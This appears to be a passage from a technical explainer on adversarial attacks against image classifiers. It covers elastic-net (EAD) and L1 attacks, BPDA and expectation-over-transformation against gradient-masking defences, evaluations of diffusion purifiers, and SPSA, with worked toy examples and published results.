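| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner | 13.62 | 0.392 | 0.044 |
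| CIFAR-10 | EAD, EN rule | 8.18 | 0.502 | 0.097 |
| CIFAR-10 | EAD, L1 rule | 6.07 | 0.613 | 0.170 |
| ImageNet | Iterative FGSM | 864.2 | 2.079 | 0.010 |
| ImageNet | Carlini-Wagner | 232.2 | 0.705 | 0.030 |
| ImageNet | EAD, EN rule | 69.47 | 1.563 | 0.238 |
| ImageNet | EAD, L1 rule | 40.90 | 1.598 | 0.293 |

All of these attacks reached the target class every time. One-step FGSM did so on only 42.5% of MNIST images, 52.3% of CIFAR-10 images and 3% of ImageNet images, even with the best epsilon for each.

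As on the three-input classifier, each method does best in the norm it was designed for. The trade-off is largest on ImageNet, where, compared with Carlini-Wagner, EAD with the L1 rule reduces the L1 norm by 82% but makes the largest single change about ten times bigger.

These norms also give a rough idea of how many values each attack changes. The number is (L1/L2)² if all the changes are the same size, and larger otherwise. On CIFAR-10, the average norms give about 1,200 of the 3,072 values for Carlini-Wagner and about 100 for EAD with the L1 rule. EAD may change more than 100 values, but it concentrates most of the distortion in far fewer values than Carlini-Wagner does.

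Chen and colleagues also compared EAD with an L1 version of iterative FGSM. With the EN rule, EAD's perturbations had an average L1 norm that was 47% smaller on MNIST, 53% smaller on CIFAR-10 and 87% smaller on ImageNet. But the L1 version of iterative FGSM is a weak baseline, because it divides the gradient by its L1 norm and moves along the result, which changes every pixel with a nonzero gradient. On the three-input classifier, it finds the same perturbation as Carlini-Wagner, with an L1 norm of 0.233, although 0.175 is possible. An attack that took full advantage of an L1 limit would first change the input with the steepest gradient.

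EAD is as slow as Carlini-Wagner, the attack it extends. IBM's *EAD Attack*, the code repository for the paper, recommends saving time by setting c to a single large value and skipping the binary search. As with Carlini-Wagner, this risks overshooting the boundary and producing a larger perturbation than necessary.

### Do sparse perturbations transfer better?

Chen and colleagues also tested whether EAD's adversarial examples fool a second network more often than Carlini-Wagner's. They generated the examples on an undefended MNIST network and tested them on a defensively distilled one, trained at a temperature of 100. At κ = 0, hardly any examples transferred. At the best κ for each attack, with random target classes, 98.6% of EAD's examples transferred under the EN rule and 98.1% under the L1 rule, compared with 87.4% for Carlini-Wagner. For the hardest target classes, the rates were 87%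 for EAD with the EN rule and 30.5% for Carlini-Wagner. Iterative FGSM stayed below 2%, but it has no equivalent of κ to adjust.

Chen and colleagues suggest that shrinking and thresholding make the perturbation more robust. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) argue similarly in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* that thresholding removes unnecessary changes to insignificant pixels. This explanation makes sense if the smallest changes exploit details of one network, while the largest affect features that both networks use. Neither paper tests the explanation directly, for instance by removing the small changes from a finished Carlini-Wagner perturbation and checking whether it transfers better.

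Better transfer would matter most to an attacker without access to the target's weights, because both attacks already broke defensive distillation almost every time when the attacker had that access.

Chen and colleagues used EAD examples for adversarial training. They used each attack to make 9,000 adversarial examples from 1,000 MNIST training images, then retrained the network on the ordinary training set plus the EAD examples, the Carlini-Wagner examples or both. Both attacks still succeeded every time but needed larger perturbations. EAD's average L1 norm rose from 14.11 to 17.04 after training on EAD examples, 15.49 after training on Carlini-Wagner examples and 16.83 after training on both. Training on both was the best defense against Carlini-Wagner, raising that attack's average L2 norm to 2.513, a small gain over the 2.468 reached with EAD examples alone. The retraining used a fixed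 set of adversarial examples rather than new ones generated as the weights changed.

### Breaking a defence outside its norm

Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network against perturbations of up to 0.3 in L-infinity, and their public challenge held attackers to the same limit. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped the limit. They attacked a set of three undefended networks with the same architecture, then applied the perturbed images to the defended one. The results on 1,000 test images include:

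| Attack | Targeted success | Average L1 | Average L-infinity | Untargeted success | Average L1 | Average L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, best epsilon | 68.5% | 188.3 | 0.60 | 99.9% | 270.5 | 0.80 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 10 | 1.1% | 34.2 | 0.55 | 4.9% | 23.2 | 0.42 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 50 | 92.9% | 117.5 | 0.99 | 99.1% | 78.7 | 0.94 |
| EAD, κ = 10 | 27.4% | 25.8 | 0.88 | 39.9% | 19.2 | 0.80 |
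| EAD, κ = 50 | 98.5% | 93.5 | 1.00 | 99.6% | 57.7 | 1.00 |

EAD succeeded more often than Carlini-Wagner at each of these settings, with less L1 distortion. But its largest change to any pixel averaged at least 0.80 at κ = 10 and about 1, the maximum possible, at κ = 50. The network was trained to resist changes of only up to 0.3.

Such results do not refute the defence. No perturbation with an L-infinity norm below 0.1 can fool the three-input classifier, and EAD's perturbation of (-0.175, 0, 0) reaches the decision boundary only because its norm is 0.175, which is above that limit. Similarly, to disprove robustness at 0.3, an attacker has to find an adversarial example within 0.3, and Sharma and Chen's own PGD examples transferred poorly within that limit.

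Sharma and Chen instead criticised the use of L-infinity as the only measure of visible distortion. PGD at an epsilon of 0.3 adds plainly visible noise across the whole image. EAD may turn a few pixels from black to white and leave the digit looking much the same. If an attacker only needs the image to pass as the same digit, a limit on the largest change to any pixel rules out many of the attacker's options. Their argument on this point is sound, and it applies to any defence that claims general robustness after training in one norm.

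Sharma and Chen's evidence that EAD's distortion is minimal is less convincing. The pictures they compare come from the attack with κ = 10, which succeeded on 39.9% of images. In the targeted attack that succeeded 98.5% of the time, the average L1 norm was 93.5. No pixel can change by more than 1, so the attack changed at least 93 of the 784 pixels on average, about an eighth of the image. They also judged the pictures themselves and did not test whether other people noticed the changes.

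Training at a larger epsilon doesn't solve the problem. When Sharma and Chen retrained the network against PGD at epsilons of 0.4 and above, its accuracy fell to about 11% even on clean images, about the same as guessing. A defender who wants protection from large changes to a few pixels needs to train against perturbations limited in another norm.

MagNet, a defence by Meng and Chen, relies on autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. A detector rejects images that differ too much from the training data, and a "reformer" replaces the rest with their reconstructions before classification. Meng and Chen reported that MagNet stopped FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner examples from an attacker who did not know about the defence. Those attacks use more than one norm, so the claim covered more than one kind of perturbation.

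In the same setting, Lu and colleagues attacked the undefended network and then passed the examples through MagNet. At the best settings, about 90% of EAD's examples on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10 got past MagNet, against 10% and 52% for Carlini-Wagner. Adding detectors and enlarging the autoencoders lowered EAD's best success rate on MNIST to 66.3%. On CIFAR-10, larger autoencoders improved the defence against Carlini-Wagner but raised EAD's best rate to 93.7%. Lu and colleagues also retrained the autoencoders to minimise absolute instead of squared errors, in case the squared error had favoured L2 perturbations, but EAD still got past the defence.

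This result counts against MagNet's claim, whereas the test on the network of Mądry and colleagues does not count against theirs. But Lu and colleagues trained their own version of MagNet and could not reproduce the original paper's strong results, so they may have attacked a weaker defence. They also report an average L1 norm smaller than the average L2 norm for several of the MNIST attacks, which is impossible under the usual definitions, so the size of those perturbations is unclear.

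### Attacks built for an L1 limit

Like Carlini-Wagner, EAD is poorly suited to testing a claim that a model is robust up to a stated limit. PGD can search within an L1 limit, but its early L1 versions did this badly. *Mind the box* (2021) attributes the weakness to the requirement that pixel values stay between 0 and 1.

Suppose that two pixels start at 0.9 and 0.5, the L1 limit is 0.4, and a step has raised them by 0.5 and 0.3. Projecting onto the L1 limit alone subtracts 0.2 from each change, which leaves (0.3, 0.1). The first pixel can rise by only 0.1 before it reaches 1, so clipping reduces the changes to (0.1, 0.1), which use only half the limit. The nearest point that satisfies both constraints is (0.1, 0.3), which uses the full limit. *Mind the box* shows how to compute this exact projection in about the same time as projecting and then clipping. It also shows that the approximation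 prevents the search from reaching parts of the permitted region.

The pixel range also affects the best direction for a step. If pixel values had no bounds, the steepest step under an L1 limit would put the whole change into the one value with the largest gradient. But each value can change by at most 1, so an attacker has to change at least 12 values to use up the customary CIFAR-10 limit of 12. The new attack, l1-APGD, therefore adapts the number of values it changes per step.

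For a fixed L1 limit, l1-APGD is the better choice because it spends every step inside the limit and needs no search over c. It is also useful for training. *Mind the box* reports that a network trained with it reached the highest robust accuracy then known at an L1 limit of 12, whereas training with standard L1 PGD failed, partly because of catastrophic overfitting. The advantage of l1-APGD is less clear for finding the smallest L1 perturbation, since an attacker would have to repeat the run at different limits.

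## How does BPDA attack a model whose gradient is missing or useless?

The attacks described so far all follow a gradient, and a defence can remove that gradient without making the model much harder to fool. Suppose a defender adds a first layer to the three-input classifier that rounds every input to the nearest multiple of 0.25. The starting point (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) passes through unchanged, so the margin is still 0.7. But changing any of these inputs by less than 0.125 no longer affects the output, so the gradient is zero. FGSM leaves the input unchanged, and PGD stays at the random point where it starts. With an epsilon of 0.15, that point fools the model only about one time in twelve. Yet the input (0.35, 0.65, 0.35) is within the limit and rounds to (0.25, 0.75, 0.25), where the margin is -1.05.

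This is a case of gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from the way a defence is built. (The Inception network trained on one-step examples also masked its gradient, but it learned to do so during training.) They describe three kinds and propose a remedy for each:

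| Kind of gradient | Typical cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered | A layer without a usable derivative, such as rounding, or numerical instability | Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) |
| Stochastic | Random changes to the input or the network each time the model runs | Averaging gradients over many random draws |
| Vanishing or exploding | A long loop of computation in front of the classifier | Reparameterisation, a search restricted to inputs that the loop leaves alone |

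### A substitute on the backward pass

Software computes a network's gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the layers in order and produces the loss. The backward pass then multiplies the layers' derivatives together, from the last layer to the first. A rounding layer contributes a factor of zero, which wipes out everything the later layers have to offer. BPDA changes only that factor:

1. Run the real model forwards, including the obstructing layer, and compute the loss.
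2. Work backwards from the loss. At the obstructing layer, use the derivative of a differentiable function that behaves similarly.
3. Give the result to PGD, Carlini-Wagner or another attack as if it were the true gradient.
4. Take a step and repeat.

Write g for the obstructing layer and f for the rest of the model. By the chain rule,

gradient of f(g(x)) = g'(x) × (gradient of f at g(x))

With several inputs, g'(x) is a matrix. Many defences clean up an image before classifying it and should change it only a little, so g(x) ≈ x. The attacker can then treat g as the identity function, whose derivative is 1, which leaves

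gradient of f(g(x)) ≈ gradient of f at g(x)

The attacker runs the image through the layer, computes the classifier's gradient at the result, and applies that gradient to the original image. Bengio and others used the same method in 2013 for networks with random units, calling it the "straight-through estimator".

A layer can stay close to the identity and still have a very different derivative. Rounding never changes a value by more than 0.125, but its slope is zero almost everywhere. The approximation works because an attacker is interested in larger changes to the input. When x1 falls from 0.5 to 0.25, its rounded value also falls by 0.25, so rounding has an average slope of 1 over that distance.

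For the rounded classifier, identity BPDA gives the margin's gradient as (4, -2, 1), the same as without rounding. PGD with steps of 0.05 from the original input then proceeds as follows:

| Steps | Input | Input after rounding | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.50, 0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50, 0.50) | 0.7 |
| 1 | (0.45, 0.55, 0.45) | (0.50, 0.50, 0.50) | 0.7 |
| 2 | (0.40, 0.60, 0.40) | (0.50, 0.50, 0.50) | 0.7 |
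| 3 | (0.35, 0.65, 0.35) | (0.25, 0.75, 0.25) | -1.05 |

The first two steps achieve nothing visible, so an attacker who stopped as soon as progress stalled would miss the third.

Rounding does protect this input slightly. The smallest L-infinity perturbation that causes an error rises from 0.1 to 0.125. But rounding makes other inputs more fragile. At (0.38, 0.5, 0.5), the plain classifier withstands changes of up to 0.031. With rounding, lowering x1 by just over 0.005 moves it across a rounding threshold, and the margin drops from 0.7 to -0.3.

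### Why the forward pass must stay real

If an attacker used the differentiable function on both passes, the attack would target the wrong model. Suppose it takes steps of 0.04 and stops at the first error. After three steps the input is (0.38, 0.62, 0.38) and the margin without rounding is -0.14, so the attack stops and the input counts as a success. But the real model rounds this input back to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and classifies it correctly. BPDA evaluates the real model at every step, so it would continue and succeed on the fourth.

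In a neural network, using the substitute on both passes would also give the attacker the classifier's gradient near x, rather than near g(x), the input the classifier actually receives. Running the real g on the forward pass avoids this error.

Thermometer encoding, a defence by Buckman and others, turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones, like the filled part of a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The row changes only in jumps, so it has no useful derivative. To compute a gradient, Athalye and colleagues replace the k-th digit with x - k/10, cut off at zero, which gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Rounding these numbers up restores the code, although the paper's formula rounds down, which would make every digit zero. The substitute has a slope of 1 for the first six digits and 0 for the others.

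These slopes are good enough for the backward pass. If the replacement were also used on the forward pass, the classifier would receive fractions such as 0.56 and 0.06 where its training inputs had a one. Athalye and colleagues found that replacing the encoding in both passes made the attack many times less effective. They also note that BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack, because each of its gradients is slightly wrong.

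### Random layers and long loops

A randomised defence has a gradient, but it changes each time the defence runs. The attacker knows how the defence draws its random numbers, but not which ones it will draw for a given image, so a perturbation tuned to one draw may fail on the next.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) attacks the average over all of the model's random draws. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker runs the model several times on the same input and averages the gradients from these runs before taking a step.

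Suppose a random layer makes the third entry of the three-input classifier's gradient 4 in half of the runs and -2 in the other half. The average is 1, as in the plain classifier. An attacker who uses a single run gets the sign wrong half the time, so PGD moves x3 back and forth. Averaging 10 runs reduces the chance of a wrong sign to 17%, and averaging 20 reduces it to 6%, but each step then takes 10 or 20 gradients instead of one. When a layer is both random and non-differentiable, the attacker uses BPDA within each run and then averages the gradients.

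Gradients vanish or explode when they are multiplied repeatedly. If a defence passes an image through 100 similar steps, multiplying the gradient by 0.9 at each step leaves about 0.00003 of it, while multiplying by 1.1 makes it almost 14,000 times larger. The gradient usually shrinks or grows at different rates in different directions, so the final gradient may describe only a few of them.

Reparameterisation lets the attacker avoid differentiating a loop in the defence. The attacker writes the input as x = h(z), with h chosen so that the loop returns h(z) unchanged, and searches over z. Suppose a defence runs a long loop that ends by replacing all three input values with their average. The loop leaves h(z) = (z, z, z) unchanged, and the classifier's margin for it is 3z - 0.8. The attacker finds an adversarial example by lowering z from 0.5 to just below 0.267, which makes the margin negative.

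### Seven of nine published defences

Athalye and colleagues tested these remedies on nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. They took all the papers that claimed robustness against white-box attackers without offering a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks fully defeated six of those and partly defeated one, within the limits that each paper had set. Five of the seven were:

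| Defence | Data | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the new attack | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% | BPDA |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% | BPDA |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% | BPDA and EOT |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | Tested only against one-step attacks | 0% | EOT |
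| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% | EOT |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | Over 95% for its strongest version | 55% | BPDA |

The L-infinity limit was 0.031, or about 8/255, for thermometer encoding, activation pruning and random resizing. The other two defences used L2.

A defence can be "fully defeated" and still keep some accuracy. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept 30%, but the network of Mądry and colleagues, which has adversarial training and no encoding, kept 47% in the same study, so the encoding made the defence worse. Buckman and others had trained their network on examples from an attack designed for the encoded values. That attack was weak, so training against it did not require the network to resist stronger attacks. On a network with the encoding but no adversarial training, it left 50% accuracy, while BPDA left none.

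The input transformations, by Guo and others, were five ways of altering an image before classification. Each called for a different combination of remedies:

- Cropping and rescaling is random but differentiable, so EOT was enough.
- JPEG compression and reducing the number of colour levels are not differentiable but change the image little, so identity BPDA was enough.
- Two methods that rebuild parts of the image, total variance minimisation and image quilting, are both random and non-differentiable, and required BPDA and EOT together.

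The attack reached its randomly chosen target class on every image. The size of the perturbations is less certain, because Athalye and colleagues give the limit as a root-mean-square change of 0.05 per value in the text but 0.005 in their summary of results.

Stochastic activation pruning, by Dhillon and others, randomly switches off network units, keeping the most active ones more often. An attack that averaged ten gradients per step reduced accuracy to 9% at an epsilon of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031. The defence also divides by numbers close to zero, which makes the gradient explode, so the attack had to work around two kinds of obfuscation.

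Random resizing, a defence by Xie and others, enlarges each image to a random size and surrounds it with a random amount of padding, with about 12,500 possible combinations. Xie and others had attacked a small fixed set of these, and dismissed an attack on many more as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues found that the fixed-set attack overfitted to those combinations. EOT instead draws a fresh random sample at each step, which represents the full range well enough. It reached the target class on every image, even though an attack counted as successful only if the model was wrong in all ten runs.

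Defense-GAN, by Samangouei and others, is the one defense that partly withstood attack. It uses a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers z into an image G(z). Defense-GAN searches for the z whose image is closest to the input, then classifies G(z) instead of the input. The search takes many steps of gradient descent, and differentiating through them gives a poor gradient.

Athalye and colleagues first tried reparameterisation with h(z) = G(z), which seems ideal here. They minimised a Carlini-Wagner objective over z and found images that the generator can produce and the classifier mislabels, with an average perturbation only about 1.4 times larger than for an undefended network. These images did not fool the actual defence, because its search for the closest z is imperfect. The search moves even images that the generator could produce exactly, which breaks the condition that the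 loop leaves h(z) unchanged. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA, which succeeded on 45% of images.

The study demonstrates BPDA and EOT on working defences, but reparameterisation only on an idealised one. BPDA also defeated PixelDefend, the study's other defence that contains a long loop, which cleans images with a generative model.

The seventh paper, by Ma and others, proposed detecting adversarial examples with a measure based on an image's distances to its nearest neighbours. The measure's derivative misleads the attacker because it describes the distances to the current neighbours, and the neighbours change as the attacker alters the image. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and made high-confidence adversarial examples for the undefended network. The detector accepted 97% of them, compared with 98% of clean images.

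The two remaining defences used adversarial training, and their accuracy stayed close to what their designers had claimed. A defence with a usable gradient can therefore withstand this kind of test.

### When the substitute is wrong

BPDA's effectiveness depends on how closely the function it uses on the backward pass approximates the step it replaces. Using the identity for a cleaning step assumes that perturbations pass through unchanged, but the step is meant to remove them, so the approximation gets worse as the cleaning works better.

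Suppose a defender's layer leaves x2 and x3 unchanged but shrinks any change to x1 by a factor of 100. The true gradient of the margin is then (0.04, -2, 1), while identity BPDA still gives (4, -2, 1). Under an L2 limit of 0.35, an attacker with the true gradient changes mainly x2 and x3 and reaches a margin of -0.08. An attacker with the BPDA gradient uses most of the limit on x1, where the change has almost no effect, and reaches only 0.31. The BPDA gradient would not weaken an L-infinity attack in this example because all the signs are right, but it could if the layer also mixed the inputs, since mixing can reverse a sign.

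Diffusion-based purification combines all of these difficulties. A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images in many small steps. To purify an image, the defender adds enough random noise to mask a possible perturbation, then runs the denoising steps and classifies the result. The best-known version, DiffPure (Nie et al., 2022), is appealing because it can protect an existing classifier without retraining it.

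Every operation in such a purifier may be differentiable, but there are many of them and they are random. Kang, Song and Li, in *DiffAttack* (2023), list the obstacles as vanishing or exploding gradients, memory and randomness. Memory is a problem because the backward pass normally needs the intermediate results of every step. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that just five denoising steps on a 256 × 256 image can require 25 gigabytes.

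Many evaluators have therefore used BPDA to save memory, although it was designed for layers without a derivative. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) describes the usual version, identity BPDA, which ignores the purifier's effect on the gradient.

### BPDA against exact gradients

Gradient checkpointing makes the exact calculation possible. The attacker runs the purifier forwards and stores only the image and the random noise at each step. On the backward pass, the software recomputes one step at a time, differentiates it, and discards the intermediate results before moving to the previous step. The stored images still take some space, but the graphics card holds the intermediate results of only one step at a time. Recomputing the steps roughly doubles the running time.

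Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, used this method to compare BPDA with exact gradients on the same 510 CIFAR-10 images. Both attacks ran PGD for 100 steps, averaging 20 random draws per gradient. The tests included DiffPure, a second diffusion purifier built on a different type of model (DDPM), and an energy-based purifier. The last of these uses a network that assigns low values, or "energies", to realistic images, and takes 1,500 small noisy steps towards lower energy. For the final accuracies, Du and colleagues averaged the classifier's output over 50 purifications of each image:

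| Purifier | Limit | Clean images | Identity BPDA | Exact gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | L-infinity, 8/255 | 93.3% | 86.1% | 41.8% |
| DiffPure | L2, 0.5 | 94.6% | 89.8% | 77.7% |
| DDPM | L-infinity, 8/255 | 90.8% | 76.5% | 35.5% |
| DDPM | L2, 0.5 | 89.8% | 85.1% | 68.2% |
| Energy-based | L-infinity, 8/255 | 84.5% | 49.8% | 6.1% |
| Energy-based | L2, 0.5 | 84.5% | 73.1% | 41.8% |

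BPDA overstated robustness in every case, by more than 40 points under L-infinity and by 12 to 31 points under L2. BPDA often needs extra steps, so a longer run might have narrowed these gaps. But under L-infinity it barely lowered DiffPure's accuracy, and an evaluator who used only BPDA would have concluded that the defence works.

Other shortcuts gave mixed results. Nie and others had used the adjoint method, which approximates the gradient by solving a second equation backwards. In Du and colleagues' tests on 100 images, it left DiffPure with 91.7% accuracy, so it was no better than BPDA, and it took 23 minutes per image, compared with 18 for the exact method. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), Lee and Kim had proposed a surrogate that differentiates through a purifier with fewer denoising steps. It left 50.6% accuracy and took about four minutes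 per image. It is reasonable for a quick test, but it missed many of the errors found with the exact gradient.

The energy-based purifier shows that an exact gradient can be uninformative too. Ignoring the noise, each of its steps moves the image from x to x - s · U'(x), where U is the energy and s the step size. The derivative of this step is

1 - s · U''(x)

where U'' is the energy's curvature. The original network was piecewise linear, so its curvature is zero almost everywhere and every derivative is exactly 1. The exact gradient is then the same as identity BPDA's, and equally blind to the way the purifier bends the image's path. Du and colleagues therefore trained a similar network with smooth units, and the table gives its results. They also compare its 6.1% with the 54.9% that the original purifier's designers reported, but this comparison involves two different networks. The drop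 from 49.8% to 6.1% on the smooth network is the fair measure. (Hill was one of the original purifier's designers.)

The same error can also occur by accident. *TARO* (2026) points out that a purifier that optimises the image while it runs computes gradients internally, and that a program may treat these as constants on the backward pass. The curvature term then disappears, so for a purifier of the form above, an attacker who believes the gradient is exact is actually using identity BPDA.

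### Is distance from the identity the cause?

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, argue that identity BPDA works on blurring and JPEG compression because these barely change an image, and fails on diffusion purifiers because they alter even clean images substantially. Wang, Zheng and colleagues made adversarial examples on a small diffusion purifier with three denoising steps, then applied them to other purifiers without any adjustment. They used 500 ImageNet-style images and an epsilon of 4/255. The attack success rates were:

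| Purifier under attack | Examples made with identity BPDA | Examples made with the three-step purifier's own gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging filter | 77.6% | 94.2% |
| Noise and Gaussian blur | 81.8% | 96.2% |
| JPEG compression | 54.2% | 82.2% |
| SSNI (diffusion) | 64.0% | 91.2% |
| MimicDiffusion | 48.6% | 80.8% |
| DCDefense (diffusion) | 22.6% | 69.6% |
| DiffPure | 15.8% | 63.6% |
| ContrastDiff (diffusion) | 15.8% | 58.0% |

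The explanation is plausible, but these figures are weak evidence for it. Both attacks ran on the same diffusion purifier, so the experiment did not test how well the identity approximates a filter or JPEG. The filters may be weaker defences, since ordinary PGD on the bare classifier, which ignores purification, also transferred to the averaging filter far more often than to DiffPure (31.4% against 6.0%). BPDA also did better on SSNI, a diffusion purifier, than on JPEG, which does not fit the pattern. The experiment does show that, on a diffusion purifier, following the purifier's own gradient produces stronger examples than treating the purifier as the identity.

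*Keep It Real* (2025) tried to imitate a diffusion purifier more closely by using a U-Net, a network that turns one image into another, as the substitute. The attack failed, which shows that a good substitute can be hard to find. The suggested reason is that the U-Net did not capture how much the purifier's outputs vary. The same work then attacked a weaker purifier, whose nine steps were few enough to differentiate in full, and estimated its worst-case accuracy at 14.1%. Because the two purifiers differ, this result doesn't measure how much using the U-Net weakened the first attack.

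### Too few random draws

Randomness can mislead an evaluation both when the attacker computes the gradient and when the evaluator checks the result. If the attacker uses too few random draws, the gradient's direction is noisy, as in the example with x3. *ADBM* (2024) judged the earlier tests of DiffPure insufficient, including some that had computed full gradients.

More draws may not always help. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that averaging over all draws can weaken an attack. If the attack needs a brighter pixel on half of the draws and a darker one on the other half, the average gradient may be close to zero, although either change would fool the model half the time. Their attack concentrates on the purifications that are easiest to exploit.

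A single purification per image gives an unstable measure of an attack's success. Du and colleagues ran one attack on DiffPure three times on the same 60 images. Accuracy was 48.3%, 56.7% and 58.3% with one purification per image, and 55.0%, 56.7% and 58.3% with 50. They also rechecked DiffAttack, whose designers had reported 46.9% accuracy for DiffPure, and measured 61.6% with 50 purifications. An attack that stops at the first error may have succeeded only because of one random purification, and the model may classify the same image correctly after the next one.

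Averaging can hide errors that an attacker could exploit by resubmitting an image. If purification leads to an error in 10% of draws, the average output is probably correct and the image counts as robust, but an attacker who can submit it 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one error. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, attribute the apparent robustness of diffusion purifiers to inaccurate gradients and to tests with a single purification, and argue that the defence collapses once an attacker may resubmit. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that researchers still disagree about how to treat randomness. Averaging suits a system that purifies each image many times before deciding, but a system that purifies once and allows repeated attempts should be judged by its worst draw.

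Evaluation practice still varies in 2026. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses BPDA with EOT because differentiating through the purifier takes too much computation. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports that a new purifier averages 66.23% accuracy across three norms under identity BPDA. Du and colleagues' results suggest that such figures could be far too high, though they tested different purifiers. Saving computation is a practical reason to choose BPDA, but Athalye and colleagues argue that taking ten times longer to break does not make a defence more robust.

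*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which tests purifiers for AI agents that act on web pages, computes exact gradients through every denoising step and uses BPDA only for JPEG compression, which has no exact gradient. Even then, extending the attack to 180 steps and adding a run of Auto-PGD lowered one purifier's accuracy by 2.5 points and another's by 15, on a sample of 20 pages.

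## How does SPSA attack using only the model's outputs?

BPDA works only if the attacker can find a good stand-in for whatever blocks the gradient. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) needs no stand-in, because the attacker measures how the model's output responds to small changes in the input. James Spall published the method in 1992 for optimisation problems in general, and Uesato and colleagues turned it into an adversarial attack. Each step works as follows:

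1. Draw n random directions. Each direction v assigns +1 or -1 to every input value, with equal probability.
2. For each direction, move the input a short distance r along v, then the same distance the opposite way, and compute the margin at both points. The difference between the margins, divided by 2r, is the slope along v.
3. Multiply the slope by v. This gives a rough estimate of the whole gradient.
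4. Average the n estimates and step in the opposite direction, which should lower the margin.
5. Move the input back into the permitted region, as in PGD.

The averaged estimate is

(1/n) × the sum over all n directions of [m(x + r·v) - m(x - r·v)] / (2r) · v

(The original formula divides by the entries of v. With entries of +1 and -1, this is the same as multiplying by them.)

"Simultaneous" refers to step 2, where every input value changes at once. Measuring the slope for each value separately would take two queries per value, or 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image. The search follows a gradient estimated from the model's outputs instead of computed by backpropagation, though papers call SPSA "gradient-free".

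The attacker needs the model's scores. Probabilities are enough unless the model has rounded one of them to zero, because the difference between two logits equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. If the model returns only its final label, the attacker can't calculate the margin, so this version of the attack doesn't work.

Uesato and colleagues start from a random point within epsilon and take steps with the Adam optimiser. Their standard settings are 8,192 directions per step, a probe size r of 0.01 and at most 100 steps. They stop early once the margin falls below -5.

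### Four directions on the three-input classifier

At the starting point (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the margin is 0.7. With a probe size of 0.01, four directions give these results:

| Direction v | Margin at x + r·v | Margin at x - r·v | Slope | Estimate of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, -1, 1) | 0.77 | 0.63 | 7 | (7, -7, 7) |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.73 | 0.67 | 3 | (3, 3, 3) |
| (1, 1, -1) | 0.71 | 0.69 | 1 | (1, 1, -1) |
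| (1, -1, -1) | 0.75 | 0.65 | 5 | (5, -5, -5) |

None of the four estimates is close to the true gradient, (4, -2, 1), but their average equals it exactly. The average is exact because three inputs have only eight possible directions, and opposite directions give the same estimate, so these four cover every case. Four random draws would do so only about 9% of the time.

Suppose that the attacker uses these four directions at every step, with an epsilon of 0.11 and a step of 0.02 times the estimated gradient:

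| Steps | Input | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.50, 0.50, 0.50) | 0.70 |
| 1 | (0.42, 0.54, 0.48) | 0.28 |
| 2 | (0.39, 0.58, 0.46) | 0.06 |
| 3 | (0.39, 0.61, 0.44) | -0.02 |

The attack succeeds after three steps and 24 queries. Using a single direction per step would also make progress. On a linear classifier, stepping against one estimate lowers the margin by the step size times the square of the slope along that direction, so the step never raises the margin. With the direction (1, 1, -1), the estimate has the wrong sign for x2 and x3, but the step still lowers the margin by 0.02. With (1, -1, 1), the step would lower the margin by 0.98 if there were no limit on the perturbation.

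### How far should the probes reach?

The estimate depends on the probe size once the model includes the layer that rounds every input to the nearest multiple of 0.25. With a probe size of 0.05, the inputs become 0.45 or 0.55, which all round back to 0.5. Every slope is zero, so the attacker learns no more than from backpropagation. With a probe size of 0.2, the inputs become 0.3 or 0.7, which round to 0.25 and 0.75. The four slopes are then 8.75, 3.75, 1.25 and 6.25, and the average estimate is (5, -2.5, 1.25), which is 25% too long but points in exactly the right direction.

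If epsilon is 0.15, these probes lie outside the permitted region, but only the final input has to stay within it. Taking a step of 0.04 times the estimate and clipping the result to the limit gives (0.35, 0.6, 0.45). The layer rounds this to (0.25, 0.5, 0.5), where the margin is -0.3.

The smaller probe can work if the attack starts from a random point. At x1 = 0.38, probes of 0.05 land on 0.33 and 0.43, which round to different values, so the attacker measures a slope for x1, though it is 2.5 times too steep. About half of the starting values within 0.15 of 0.5 are close enough to a rounding threshold for this to happen.

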